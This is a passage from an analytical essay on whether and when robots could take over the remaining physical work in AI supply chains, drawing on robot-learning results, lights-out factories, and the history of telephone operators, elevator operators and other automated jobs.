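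The 35% is the most important number here. Even if nearly all the difficulty is shared across tasks, people will probably still have something essential to do because of small obstacles that each affect one task, such as a crawl space too narrow for the robot.

### One general robot or many simple machines

Cotra expects physical tasks to share most of the difficulty of being automated, because that is what happened with mental work. Engineers first automated arithmetic, chess and certain kinds of search, each with its own method. Language models then learned to code, converse, write essays and answer history questions at around the same time, because companies trained them on a very broad range of text. She thinks physical work is following the same path. Past factory machines each did one job, and self-driving cars handle a wide range of situations but can only drive. Mining, building power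 stations and dealing with surprises would need general-purpose robots, which would also help with obscure components that no company would bother to automate separately.

Lee thinks companies will usually get better value from a simpler robot than from a humanoid. He argues that for most tasks the simpler robot can already do 90% of the work, as long as someone puts the box of parts next to it, and that it is cheaper, more durable and easier to repair.

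A calculation by Binder shows what the two sides disagree about. A $30,000 humanoid robot that works around the clock and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks. But if a simple machine already does 90% of the job, the robot saves only $3 an hour and takes more than a year to pay for itself, unless it can look after several machines. A robot that needed $5,000 of repairs every week would never pay for itself, because a week of nonstop work at $30 an hour is worth only about $5,000.

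Lee's argument is convincing for the next several years, but it is about what is profitable while people are available to carry the boxes. It also weakens if robots become as cheap and reliable as Binder expects. Lee would change his mind if the number of humanoids grew rapidly, even if they weren't very good.

The number of humanoids could be a misleading sign, though, because the software may be the general-purpose part. One AI model can control many differently shaped robots, including arms bolted to a workbench. If that model gained a new skill, machines that look nothing like people could all become more capable at once.

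### Touch, hands and control

Language models learned from a huge amount of text people had already written. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no similar body of data exists for skilled handwork. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In one experiment he describes, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long.

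Engineers had long been able to record and replay sound and pictures, which helped them build AI that recognizes speech and images, but they had no comparable way to record touch. The humanoid makers Tesla and Figure were training their robots mainly on video of people at work. Brooks thinks such video leaves out most of what hands do. He also pointed out that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industry.

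The experiment with the match counts slightly against him, because the woman did eventually light it. Taking four times as long would ruin a business, but an AI maintaining a power station could often work that slowly. People have also started to record touch. In November 2026, Ant Group's robotics subsidiary released a touch model for robot hands trained on nearly 5,000 hours of real touch data from three types of sensor, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Ant Group : Robbyant publie en open source LingBot-Touch* (2026). That is still little compared with the 50,000 hours of video used to train another recent robot model.

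Binder thinks control has limited robots more than hardware has. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over 50 years, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines controlled by people have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have also built structures under water and performed surgery. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

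These examples show that crude hands can do a lot of skilled work. They are weaker evidence that crude hands can do all of it, since people used remote control mainly where nobody could go in person. An amputee can also feel forces through the rest of the arm, while many robots sense force poorly.

One way to separate the two limits is to compare how well people and an AI control the same robot. Ai, Amin and colleagues did this in *π0.7*, using a model that the startup Physical Intelligence released in April 2026. Ten expert operators, who averaged 375 hours of experience controlling robots remotely, tried to fold a shirt with a heavy two-armed industrial robot that they had never used for that task. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and the model, which had no laundry data from that robot, succeeded 80% of the time.

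On this task, AI had therefore caught up with expert operators' first attempts at controlling the robot. This supports Binder, since the improvement was in control. But people folding shirts by hand almost never fail, so the arms and grippers could account for part of the remaining gap. Letting the operators practice would show how much of the gap is due to the hardware.

Whether robots are limited mainly by control or by their hands affects how suddenly machines could take over. If control is the main limit, as Cotra also believes, a software update could make every robot already in use more capable overnight. If the hands are the limit, somebody has to build and install new ones.

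### What robots can do in late 2026

The best evidence for a shared ability is that one general model can now match models each trained for a single job. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 made espresso, folded laundry and assembled boxes about as well as separate specialist models, and that it folded mixed laundry and assembled boxes faster. In 2025, to show how far robots had to go, Brooks cited a "humanoid robot Olympics" of tasks that any eight-year-old can do. By that December, Physical Intelligence had solved a series of difficult tasks in its own Robot Olympics by training its model further on them. π0.7 could then do several of these tasks, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a shirt inside out, without the extra training.

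Robots are much less reliable at unfamiliar work. π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. At 70%, a job made up of five new tasks in a row would succeed only 17% of the time without retries.

Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. The company had never shown it this task, though staff found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in the training data. On its own, the robot made a few false starts and got only partway, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The company then trained the model on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the task alone. Teaching robots this way takes few resources, and an AI could perhaps give the instructions instead of a person.

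Unfamiliar surroundings also cause failures. Le Fil Robotique's *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model trained first on 50,000 hours of first-person video and then on robots. On a simulated benchmark, it succeeded 92% of the time in tidy scenes like those it had practiced in and 69% when the scenes varied randomly.

Other developers are working on the same weaknesses. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that Figure's October 2026 system is meant to apply its skills in unfamiliar homes and to unfamiliar objects. Cotra points to Google DeepMind's videos of robots coping with small changes around them. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that researchers at a major robotics conference in November had shifted their attention from walking to delicate work such as aligning gears and connecting cables. That work is much closer than folding shirts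 to what is needed in a data center or chip plant, but much of this training happens in simulation.

Robots are also slow, though this may not matter much for independence. A robot working at a quarter of human speed, 168 hours a week, gets as much done as a person working 42 hours. It would be too slow only for urgent jobs, such as responding to alarms at a coal plant.

### Work that lasts a whole shift

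Paid work shows how often a robot needs help, which can't be learned from a demonstration that it can do a task once. In Physical Intelligence (2026), two customers describe using an earlier model, π0.6. Ultra's robot packed real orders in a warehouse for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, and Weave's robot folded clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) puts the laundry robot's autonomy at 92% and the packing robot's speed at 165 items an hour.

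Both companies had trained the model further for the job and had remote staff who stepped in when it failed. If 96.4% is a share of working time, the packing robot needed about 17 minutes of help in an eight-hour shift, and one person could support up to 27 such robots, or 12 at 92%.

Driverless taxis show how long such support can last. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. Waymo now has a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, and Brooks lists three groups of people who still support them: customer agents who talk to passengers, remote staff who give the cars guidance in unclear situations, and gig workers who close doors that passengers left open.

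This arrangement can fail when many robots need help at the same time. If one person supports 27 robots and all of them get stuck at once, 26 have to wait. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars reached more than 7,000 dark traffic lights. The cars can treat a dark light as a stop sign, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. So many requests came in at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections.

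A general model could make this problem worse, because robots that share the same software also share its flaws. A single bad update could stop more tasks as more of them come to depend on the same model. The risk would be higher for an AI that lost all human help, because thousands of robots would face unfamiliar situations at once with no people to step in.

### Building, placing and repairing the robots

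Even if one model learned to do all the remaining human tasks in the same month, AI would still depend on people until enough robots were in place. Counterpoint Research estimates that companies shipped more than 38,000 humanoids worldwide in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter (Modern Robotics, *China's humanoid robot makers explained*, 2026). The number is uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three estimates for the first half of the year, ranging from 19,100 to more than 30,000.

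Few of these robots do industrial work. Of the 22,000 robots in Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year, more than 60% went into entertainment, education, research and data collection, and 19% into guiding visitors and retail. Manufacturing took 13%, or about 2,900 robots, and logistics took 5% (杨, 2026, *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%*). Some of the industrial robots do real production work, including a group that the Chinese company AgiBot placed on electronics and car-parts lines. But most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places (东方财富网, 2026, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*).

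These figures leave out other robots that run general models. Amazon, for example, has a new model running on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub.

Cotra asked whether we should simply extrapolate humanoid production once everyone agrees that the robots are good enough. The table shows this extrapolation from 50,000 robots in 2026, on the assumption that none wear out. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, so the faster case continues the recent pace. The first target roughly represents the millions of bodies that Cotra thinks an AI civilization would need, and the second is the low end of Lee's range.

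| Growth in yearly production | 10 million robots built by | 100 million robots built by |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 2033 | 2036 |
| Quadruples every year | 2030 | 2032 |

Lee agrees that production and costs become fairly predictable once a trend is under way, but he objects that repairs don't follow the same curve. AgiBot, which had made 20,000 humanoids by September, told Global Times that building a prototype, mass-producing it and maintaining it for years are separate challenges (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

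Suppose 10 million robots work around the clock, each breaks down once every 1,000 hours, and a repair takes two hours. About 20,000 repairs are then under way at any moment. Robots that can do these repairs would occupy only 0.2% of the fleet, but if only people can do them, they require about 84,000 technicians working 40-hour weeks. If each robot broke down once a week, as in Lee's example of a robot that keeps wearing out its elbow motor, the repairs would require 500,000 technicians.

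Robots can last much longer than that. One of Brooks's Sawyer robots had worked for 35,236 hours when an Oregon factory retired it in 2025. But Sawyer doesn't walk, which makes it easier to keep running. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that humanoids ran for minutes on a charge, couldn't recharge themselves and needed a person to help them up after a fall. Makers may fix all three problems soon, since none seems to require a scientific breakthrough. Manufacturers publicize shipments far more than hours between failures, though hours between failures matter more for independence from human labor.

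AI could do without people before robots had reached every site. Suppose a production chain needs 100 kinds of site, such as copper mines and power stations, and the world has 100 of each. If robots reached a random 5% of sites, the chance that they had reached at least one of every kind would be 55%. At 10%, it would be almost certain. But some kinds have only one site, such as ASML's assembly plant, and people would remain essential until robots reached those. Companies also don't choose sites at random, so isolated sites with little to gain from automation could easily be among the last to be automated.

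The number of people in the supply chain might even rise at first. Binder expects robot production to go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years of AI matching human cognitive work. In the meantime, companies would compete for construction workers and machinery, and more people might work in factories. Machines could therefore suddenly become able to do all the work while AI continued to depend on people for several more years.

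### How to tell whether failures share a cause

Whether the last human tasks are automated together depends on why robots still fail at them. Researchers can test this by removing part of a model's training data and seeing what gets worse. Ai and colleagues removed the 20% of their robot data that covered the widest variety of tasks, and the model became much worse at new tasks. Removing a random 20% did far less harm. Experience with some tasks therefore helps with others, as we would expect if they share an underlying ability.

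The evidence from paid work is less clear. Adding Weave's own laundry data to the model's general training halved the number of times people had to step in, and Ultra's own data also improved its results. If every new workplace needs its own data, obstacles that affect only one task are still common, and the 35% case in the first table is more realistic than the 95% case.

A better test would give several generations of robots the same list of, say, 100 maintenance jobs from power stations and chip plants. If a new model succeeded at dozens of jobs it had never practiced, the earlier failures probably had a common cause. If each generation fixed only a few jobs, and each fix needed its own data or tool, the failures probably had separate causes. Researchers could then have an expert control the same robot on the remaining jobs. Any failures that disappeared would be due to control, and one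 better model might fix them all. If the expert failed too, researchers could fit the robot with hands that have a better sense of touch and count how many of the failures went away.

Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in real use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036, though he accepts that it may improve markedly. Results like those of π0.7 make this look too pessimistic for folding and packing. They are much weaker evidence about tasks like replacing a transformer or clearing a blocked coolant pipe, where a failed attempt can do damage that the robot can't undo.

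## What people still do in lights-out factories

General-purpose robots are too new to have a long record in industry, but companies have been trying to run factories without people since the 1970s. A plant designed to run with few or no people on the floor is called a lights-out factory because machines can work in the dark. Their owners have had strong financial reasons to eliminate human tasks, so the tasks that remain are a clue to which human work in the AI production chain could last longest.

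### Early forecasts

From 1973 to 1976, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry supported a study of "unmanned manufacturing". As Freitas and Zachary describe it, a crew of 10 would replace about 750 workers, running the factory around the clock and making about 2,000 different parts. The study's goals included self-reproduction. The study led to a seven-year national research program with a budget of about $57 million.

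In 1980 the Japanese company Fanuc, which makes robots and machine tool controls, announced a plant where robots would build other robots. It expected to need 100 supervisory staff in the first year and 200 after five years, less than a tenth of the workforce of an ordinary machine factory with the same output. The plant opened in January 1981 and ran one or two of its three daily shifts with nobody present, according to Freitas and Merkle. They also cite an account that the plant failed economically and eventually closed, before Fanuc tried again in 1998.

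IBM also hoped to assemble printers without people in the 1980s, one of its general managers, Steve Ward, recalled in The Wall Street Journal's *Working Without Workers* (2002). He and his colleagues found that "to get the last person out cost a ton of money". IBM benefited more from spending the money on products that were easier to assemble.

### What the plants achieved

Fanuc later came closer to its original plan. By 2003, robots at a plant near Mount Fuji were building about 50 robots a day and running unsupervised for up to a month at a time, according to a CNN Money report cited in New Atlas' *Xiaomi's self-optimizing autonomous factory will make 10M+ phones a year*. Tilley, an expert at the consultancy McKinsey, mentions a Fanuc plant with four workers per shift. Fanuc's own *Introduction of Factories* is more modest. It says that the company's machining plants can run unmanned for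 long hours, "including nights and weekends", but that workers and robots together assemble the heavy parts of some of its machines.

Reported headcounts differ for the Philips razor factory in Drachten, in the Netherlands. Tilley writes that robots there outnumber the nine production workers by more than 14 to 1. Markoff (2012), in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker*, reported 128 robot arms and several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth of the workforce at a sister plant in China where people assembled the razors by hand. The two counts may come from different years or include different jobs. Keeping three dozen people on duty at all times would require about 150 employees working 40-hour weeks.

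Descriptions of Xiaomi's phone factory in Changping, Beijing, vary even more. When the factory opened in February 2024, Xinhua (2024) reported that robots did most of the work. That July, chief executive Lei Jun said that "100% of the key processes are automated", which New Atlas took to mean that nobody worked on the lines. *One Smartphone Every Six Seconds* (Chiang, 2025) reported that a Xiaomi marketing director later put the automation rate at 81%. All three descriptions can be true, because a company can choose which processes to call "key".

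Journalists who visited Xiaomi's Beijing factory in 2026 reported about 220 workers on a single 310-meter line. Zhakiyanova (2026) writes in *Inside Xiaomi's Beijing factory* that the workers inspect phones, step in when something unusual happens and take final responsibility for quality. Schmidt adds in *Factory visit at Xiaomi* that people clean camera lenses under a microscope. The line makes 600 phones an hour. A conventional line needs about 450 people to make 300, so it would take about 900 to match that output.

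The table compares the forecasts with the two plants for which a conventional equivalent is available.

| Factory | Date | People | Share of the conventional workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese ministry's study | 1970s forecast | 10 | 1.3% |
| Fanuc's robot plant | 1980 forecast for its fifth year | 200 | Less than 10% |
| Philips, Drachten | 2012 | Several dozen per shift | About 10% |
| Xiaomi, Changping | 2026 | About 220 on one line | About 24% |

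These products differ a lot, and phones are unusually fiddly to assemble, so the higher figure for 2026 doesn't mean automation has gone backwards.

Heavy industry can take more of its workers off the factory floor. *探访“黑灯工厂”* (Wu and Hong, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes an ore-processing works at Guanbaoshan where robots inspect and clean the area around two large mills, while staff control the whole process from a room two kilometers away. It also describes a machine-tool maker in Shenyang that has converted three workshops to run in the dark. The company's AI system raises an alarm if it detects someone smoking, so people evidently still go in.

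Chip plants matter more for AI. Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2004 that chipmakers had dreamed of lights-out plants for two decades. The cost of getting all the equipment to work together had held them back, but the need to reduce contamination was pushing automation closer to 100%. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* lists TSMC and Samsung among the companies with heavily automated production today. Yet even a chip plant where nobody carries wafers could stop soon after ASML's technicians left.

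### The tasks that remain

Repair is probably the most important human task left, because every automated machine eventually needs it. Singh (2026), in *Where are We in Lights-Out Manufacturing in 2026?*, explains that an unattended plant needs systems that predict equipment failures, but most companies have tried this only in pilot projects. Many of their systems display sensor readings but can't act on them, so someone has to be on duty to read them. Even when a system predicts a failure perfectly, someone still has to replace the worn part.

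Repair also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Huxiu's *让制造业回流，美国还面临着一个“大缺口”* (2026), a translation of an essay by the engineer Jesh Ramesh, describes technicians who diagnose faults by sound and vibration and remember old modifications missing from the records. Ramesh used to manage maintenance for a group of paper mills. He now develops maintenance technology, which gives him a reason to emphasize the problem, but his account fits what Lee says about chip plants.

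Changeover, or preparing a line for a different product, also often limits lights-out production. Singh finds that such production works best when a machine makes the same part for weeks. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* warns that a completely dark plant gets harder to run with more product variants, and suggests keeping only some areas dark. At the machine-tool maker Okuma, operators make small batches by day and robots make medium-sized ones at night, according to Seisanzai Japan. Xiaomi has cut the changeover to a new phone from a week to ten hours.

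AI that only had to maintain itself would still need many changeovers, even though it wouldn't have to launch a new phone every year, because spare parts are made in small batches. A supply chain with thousands of kinds of machine needs a few copies each of a very large number of parts, and Okuma still gives that kind of production to people.

People also handle cases that the designers didn't expect. The Wall Street Journal describes a small machine shop that ran well overnight until it took an order in a costly alloy. A die broke while nobody was there, the machine couldn't raise an alarm, and the loss wiped out the quarter's profit. All About Industries reports that two workshops at Xiaomi's appliance factory in Wuhan run without human intervention "under normal conditions". Companies rarely publish how often conditions are abnormal, though that matters at least as much for independence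 from human labor as how the factory runs normally.

Quality judgment overlaps with both repair and odd cases. Xiaomi says that 99% of its phones come out without defects. Making a phone takes more than 200 steps, so if a mistake at any step ruined the phone, each step would have to succeed about 99.995% of the time on average. People inspect and intervene to achieve that 99%, and the figure could be much lower without them. AI wouldn't need to catch a scratched case, which would bother a customer, but it would need to catch a flawed bearing or circuit board.

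The other remaining human jobs are in supply and construction. At IBM's keyboard factory in Texas, people didn't touch the product, but they drove the trucks that brought materials and took the keyboards away. In Changping, workers load components into machines and move finished phones to the packaging equipment, according to *Inside Xiaomi's near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds* (Duc, 2026). Engineers also have to design and debug most robotic assembly lines for a single product. Every factory eventually wears out or becomes obsolete, so Freitas and Zachary wanted their lunar factory to be able to build its own successor.

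### Why these tasks are left until last

Companies usually automate the easy parts of a job and leave the rest to people. *Automation Should Be Like Iron Man, Not Ultron*, an article on running computer systems, calls this the leftover principle. As the easy tasks disappear, the work left to people gets harder on average. The remaining tasks also come up less often, so people get less practice at them.

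But people still do some tasks that a machine could do, because the tasks are rare. Suppose a technician who costs $50 an hour spends two hours a month freeing a jammed conveyor. That costs the company $1,200 a year, so a $200,000 machine for the job would take more than 160 years to pay for itself. This is probably much of what Ward meant by the cost of getting the last person out.

People may still work in lights-out factories only because they are cheaper than machines, so their presence doesn't show that their work is impossible to automate.

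The tasks left to people can also get easier. The article describes a team that automated the handling of faulty servers in a large cloud system. With fewer tasks to think about, the team reconsidered the hardest one, a rescue procedure that risked losing customers' data to avoid a reboot. They replaced it with a simpler procedure that was already automated.

### Where the factory ends

After automation, the same team usually received less than one alert a week, down from one or two a day. But when a server needed a physical repair, the software sent a work order to technicians in the data center, and a count of only the team's own work would have left those technicians out.

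Counts of workers in lights-out factories often leave out people elsewhere whose work keeps the factory running. The industrial-gas company Air Products runs many small plants with no full-time operators on site. The Wall Street Journal describes how an operator at home watches several of them, tries to fix faults by computer and drives over if that fails. The plants pipe gas directly to customers such as steel mills. A mill couldn't run for long without the gas, but a count of its own staff would leave out that operator.

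Work can also move to another company without changing. Markoff describes a grocery warehouse in Arizona where an automated storage system eliminated 106 jobs, about 20% of the workforce. Senior employees maintained the system at first, but its German manufacturer later took over the maintenance and hired other people to do it. The warehouse employed fewer people, but the maintenance took as much human labor as before.

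Fanuc's month-long runs depended on outsiders too. Kusuda (2008), in *Direct input and output system*, attributes the company's 720-hour unattended operation partly to a system for moving materials created by an engineer at another firm, Seibu Electric. At 50 robots a day, a month's run also uses up the parts for 1,500 robots, and some of those parts come from suppliers that employ people.

Self-sufficiency depends on the entire supply chain, so lights-out plants are evidence only that machines can run certain stages of production without people for a while.

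### Whether human work has fallen or moved

Zitz (2026), in *Automation And Robotics Will Not Solve Your Workforce Problem*, argues that automation moves demand for labor from operators to technicians and trainers. Ramesh makes a similar argument, which he calls the automation paradox. Huxiu reports that US employment in the relevant repair occupations is likely to grow by 14%, and that as many as 60% of manufacturers in one survey found maintenance technicians very hard to hire.

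Some of the work has clearly moved to people elsewhere who build the machines, write the software and repair the equipment, but the total has probably fallen a lot. Xiaomi's line employs about 680 fewer people than a conventional factory would need for the same output. To cancel that saving, the line would have to keep another 680 people busy elsewhere, which seems unlikely for a single line. However, the comparison is Xiaomi's own and might not count everyone who supports the line today.

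The remaining workers may also be harder to replace. An operator can often learn to load parts in days, but a technician may need years to learn the faults of a particular machine. A company can therefore employ far fewer people and depend more heavily on each of them. Cotra's workers with earpieces would be easier to replace, and that arrangement would become much more plausible if AI learned to diagnose faults as well as Ramesh's technicians do.

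### The last few percent after 45 years

Since Fanuc's plant opened in 1981, unattended runs have grown from a shift to as long as a month. Extending them to several years would be harder than this progress suggests, because broken machines would accumulate. Suppose a plant has 100 machines, each of which breaks down on average once every 10,000 hours, and nobody repairs them. About 7 would have stopped after a month, which a plant with some spare capacity could tolerate, but about 58 would have stopped after a year.

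The last few percent of human work can persist for decades, but this record doesn't show that it must, because almost every company could hire somebody more cheaply than it could finish the automation. Companies also automated these plants mostly with machines built for one task. If general-purpose robots share skills across tasks, as Cotra expects, the slow progress since 1981 will be a poor guide to future progress.

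Having people nearby may even prolong the need for them. Samuel Pierson, who ran a plastics company in Connecticut, first tried lights-out production in 1974 and gave up because the machines couldn't keep making precise parts for hours. When better machines arrived in the 1990s, he put them in a separate building so that his staff couldn't fiddle with them. In his experience, people find ways to keep a faulty process going, so the company never fixes the fault. He preferred to find the machine stopped the next morning and work out why.

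## How long the last human jobs lasted in automated industries

Machines eventually replaced nearly everyone who connected local telephone calls or operated elevators, but in both cases people kept doing the work for decades after a working machine existed. We can learn little from lights-out factories about how a last human job ends, because they have existed for only about 45 years and nearly all of them still rely on people.

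### AT&T's telephone operators

In early telephone networks, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine to do this in 1889, but AT&T, which ran most of the US network, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. By the 1920s, AT&T was the country's largest employer, and operators made up about half of its workforce. It replaced its last manual exchange, on California's Santa Catalina Island, in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) examine why automating the operators' work took nearly 90 years in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*.

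Technical limits partly explain the first 30 years of delay. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators, who were fast and accurate. By 1917 the equipment had improved enough for AT&T's engineers to recommend it for large cities.

Large cities automated first because the difficulty of manual switching grows much faster than the number of subscribers. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible connections, so ten times as many subscribers means about 100 times as many connections. In Feigenbaum and Gross's analysis, the savings from machines grow at the same rate as the connections. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in their data had at least partly automated, compared with 31% of cities ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of smaller ones.

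Dial service reached 32% of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. Converting the remaining 40% took another 38 years. The Great Depression and a wartime copper shortage slowed the work, but too briefly to explain the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute it mainly to the many small exchanges, where machines saved little. Catalina Island, for example, had only about 2,000 residents when it switched to dial.

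### Why AT&T couldn't just replace the operators

Operators also timed calls, wrote billing tickets, handled emergencies and helped callers who didn't know a number. To replace operators, AT&T needed telephones with dials, new directories, new accounting methods and technicians to maintain the equipment. The public also had to learn to dial. Callers in large cities were used to asking for an exchange by name and then giving four digits, so AT&T put letters next to the digits on the dial to let them dial a three-character code for the exchange.

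Feigenbaum and Gross model a company in which one shared task, such as switching, is part of every activity. Each activity also has a task of its own. Automating either task lowers the activity's cost by α/2. The cost is also lower by β if both tasks are manual or both are automated. Suppose each activity would cost 1 without these savings, and α and β are both 0.2.

| What the company automates | Cost of each activity |
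|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 |
| Only the shared task | 0.9 |
| Everything | 0.6 |

Automating only the shared task raises costs whenever β is greater than α/2, even though the machine is cheaper than the worker, because the machine doesn't fit the rest of the business. The company then does best to wait until it can afford to change everything at once. Gans and Goldfarb's model also produces sudden jumps in automation, but they result from how workers divide their time.

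AT&T made its own equipment, had plenty of capital, and could study smaller companies that already used Strowger's system, all of which should have made automation easier. Automation was also slow outside AT&T's regulated monopoly, in the United Kingdom and Australia, where state-owned postal organizations ran the telephones. Both countries opened their first automatic exchange in 1912, but the United Kingdom didn't close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia didn't close its last until 1991.

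### What happened when a city switched

Preparing a telephone exchange for automation usually took two to three years, but the changeover itself took only a few minutes, according to Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). They used newspaper reports and AT&T records to date the changeover in hundreds of cities, then compared census data from before and after. The number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80%.

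Operator employment didn't fall to zero, because the machines connected only local calls. Operators still handled long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies. This work was more complex, so the remaining operators tended to be older and more experienced. Telephone companies also employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers after automating.

Women who had been operators before the switch were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who were working tended to have lower-paying jobs. Later groups of young women were as likely to work as earlier groups, and often worked as secretaries or in restaurants.

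National employment figures barely reflected the change. The US telephone industry employed about 171,000 women in 1917 and 203,000 in 1937. Most large cities had at least some dial service by 1937, but employment had risen because the number of calls had grown by 54%. In 1940 operators still made up 55% of the industry's workers in cities, about the same share as in 1910. Over those 30 years, the makeup of the workforce gave almost no indication that machines were getting closer to taking over local switching.

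### Elevators and the 1950 census

In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), the economist Bessen checked what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations listed in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, but he attributed only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, mainly to automation. According to Fox News, he attributed another 32 to falling demand and five to obsolete technology. The first group includes boardinghouse keepers, and the second includes telegraph operators.

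The count covers whole occupations, but Bessen stresses that the same 60 years also brought a great deal of partial automation. Machines had taken over all of AT&T's local switching, but telephone operators don't count as eliminated because some still did other work. The census also merges occupations that become very small into larger categories, so a job can disappear from the list while a few people still do it.

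Elevators could run without operators long before most of them did. In 1891 Andrew Coyle applied for a patent on a system with a button for each floor and automatic stops, according to *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, a series by the historian Gray in Elevator World. Coyle's system could serve only one passenger or group at a time, so the first operatorless elevators went into private homes and small apartment buildings, Gray writes. Busy office towers needed a system that could coordinate several cars. Gray reports that Otis engineers finished one of the first in early 1925.

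The first new office building with self-service elevators opened in Dallas only around 1950, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011). In *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, Miller (2026) attributes the switch to self-service to several ordinary forces. He rejects the popular explanation, which he used to repeat himself, that passengers were afraid to ride alone until a 1945 operators' strike forced the change. Some passengers were certainly nervous. In 1954 Westinghouse introduced an elevator with a recorded voice meant to ease the change, according to Elevator World's *Talking Elevators*. In 1963 some young women in New York still refused to board an empty car, according to Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*.

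By then the job was disappearing quickly. A union president estimated that New York had 10,000 operators left in 1963, down from 35,000 in 1950. Nationally, the number fell from 114,473 in 1950 to "essentially zero" by 1990, according to Al Día News' *Will robots dis-employ us all?*.

A few people still work as elevator operators. The Fine Arts Building in Chicago planned to run the city's last human-operated elevators until the end of 2026, according to Elevator World's *The Closing of the Last Human Operated Elevators in Chicago*. The elevators probably date from 1898 (Goodwin 2025, *The Last Human-Operated Elevators in Chicago*). The building is replacing them because parts have become too expensive and the last mechanic who services them is retiring. The operators are therefore losing their jobs partly because of a labor shortage in another job.

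### Weavers, bank tellers and typesetters

In three other cases Bessen describes, machines took over much of the work without eliminating the human role. During the 19th century, machines replaced 98% of the labor needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose. Each weaver could make 50 times as much cloth, so output must have grown more than 50-fold. Lee expects something similar when companies automate most of a job and then expand production.

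Cash machines took over much of a bank teller's handling of money, but they also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches. Tellers still did the work the machines didn't, and more branches meant more of that work. Bessen found that the number of full-time-equivalent tellers had grown by 2% a year since 2000.

A job can end while a person keeps doing part of the work, as happened in typesetting. Designers used to draw a page and send it to typesetters, who assembled it and redid it after each round of corrections. Desktop publishing software let designers produce the finished page themselves. Typesetter employment fell and designer employment rose.

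| Work | First working machine | When machines did most of it | Last human role | Main reasons people remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's local switching | 1889 | By 1940 | Ended in 1978 | Poor early equipment, links to other work, small exchanges |
| Driving elevators in the US | 1890s | By 1963 in New York | Nearly gone by 1990, with a few left in 2026 | Heavy traffic in large buildings, nervous passengers |
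| Weaving | 1780s | 19th century | Continues | Remaining tasks, rising demand |
| Handling cash in banks | 1960s | Around 2000 | Continues | Tellers' other tasks, more branches |
| Typesetting | 1980s (desktop publishing) | 1980s and 1990s | Moved to designers | Someone still had to design the page |

### Why these cases can't give a typical delay

These five cases are not a random sample. People retell the story of the elevator operator because what happened to the job was unusual, and Feigenbaum and Gross chose AT&T because its automation took so long. Quick and easy automation gets less attention, such as the automatic washers and dryers that Feigenbaum and Gross mention, which replaced laundering by hand with few other changes. Tasks that machines take over within a surviving job are even easier to forget. A list of famous cases therefore probably makes long delays look more common than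 they are.

The sample is also biased the other way, toward short delays. Every case starts with a working machine, so the sample excludes work that no machine could do. In weaving and banking, the human role hasn't ended, so the full delay is still unknown.

The delay also depends on the starting point. AT&T took 89 years from Strowger's invention, but 61 from its own engineers' recommendation. For elevators, the delay until 1990 was 99 years from Coyle's design, 65 from Otis's traffic system and about 40 from the Dallas office building. None of these numbers is a good forecast for AI, but the reasons for the delays may still apply.

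### Which delays would still affect AI companies

Public trust would probably matter least. Elevators needed operators until passengers were willing to ride without them, but a chip production line has no passengers. Power plants are a partial exception, since people living near a nuclear plant might well object to it running without operators.

Unions could slow automation at existing sites. *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (Freeman, 2021) found that New York unions in the 1950s and 1960s, including those of printers and longshoremen, protected their current members' jobs better than jobs for the next generation. But companies could move away. In 1954, workers at a Brooklyn razor factory occupied the factory for two weeks to resist a move to Virginia. The company moved anyway and transferred only 18 production workers. That dispute was about relocation rather than automation. An AI company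 could similarly build an automated plant elsewhere instead of converting an old one, though it couldn't do this with a mine or a dam.

Regulation can slow or encourage automation. AT&T needed approval to change its prices, but the rules tied its profits to its capital, which gave it a reason to buy machines. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore doubt that regulation explains the delay.

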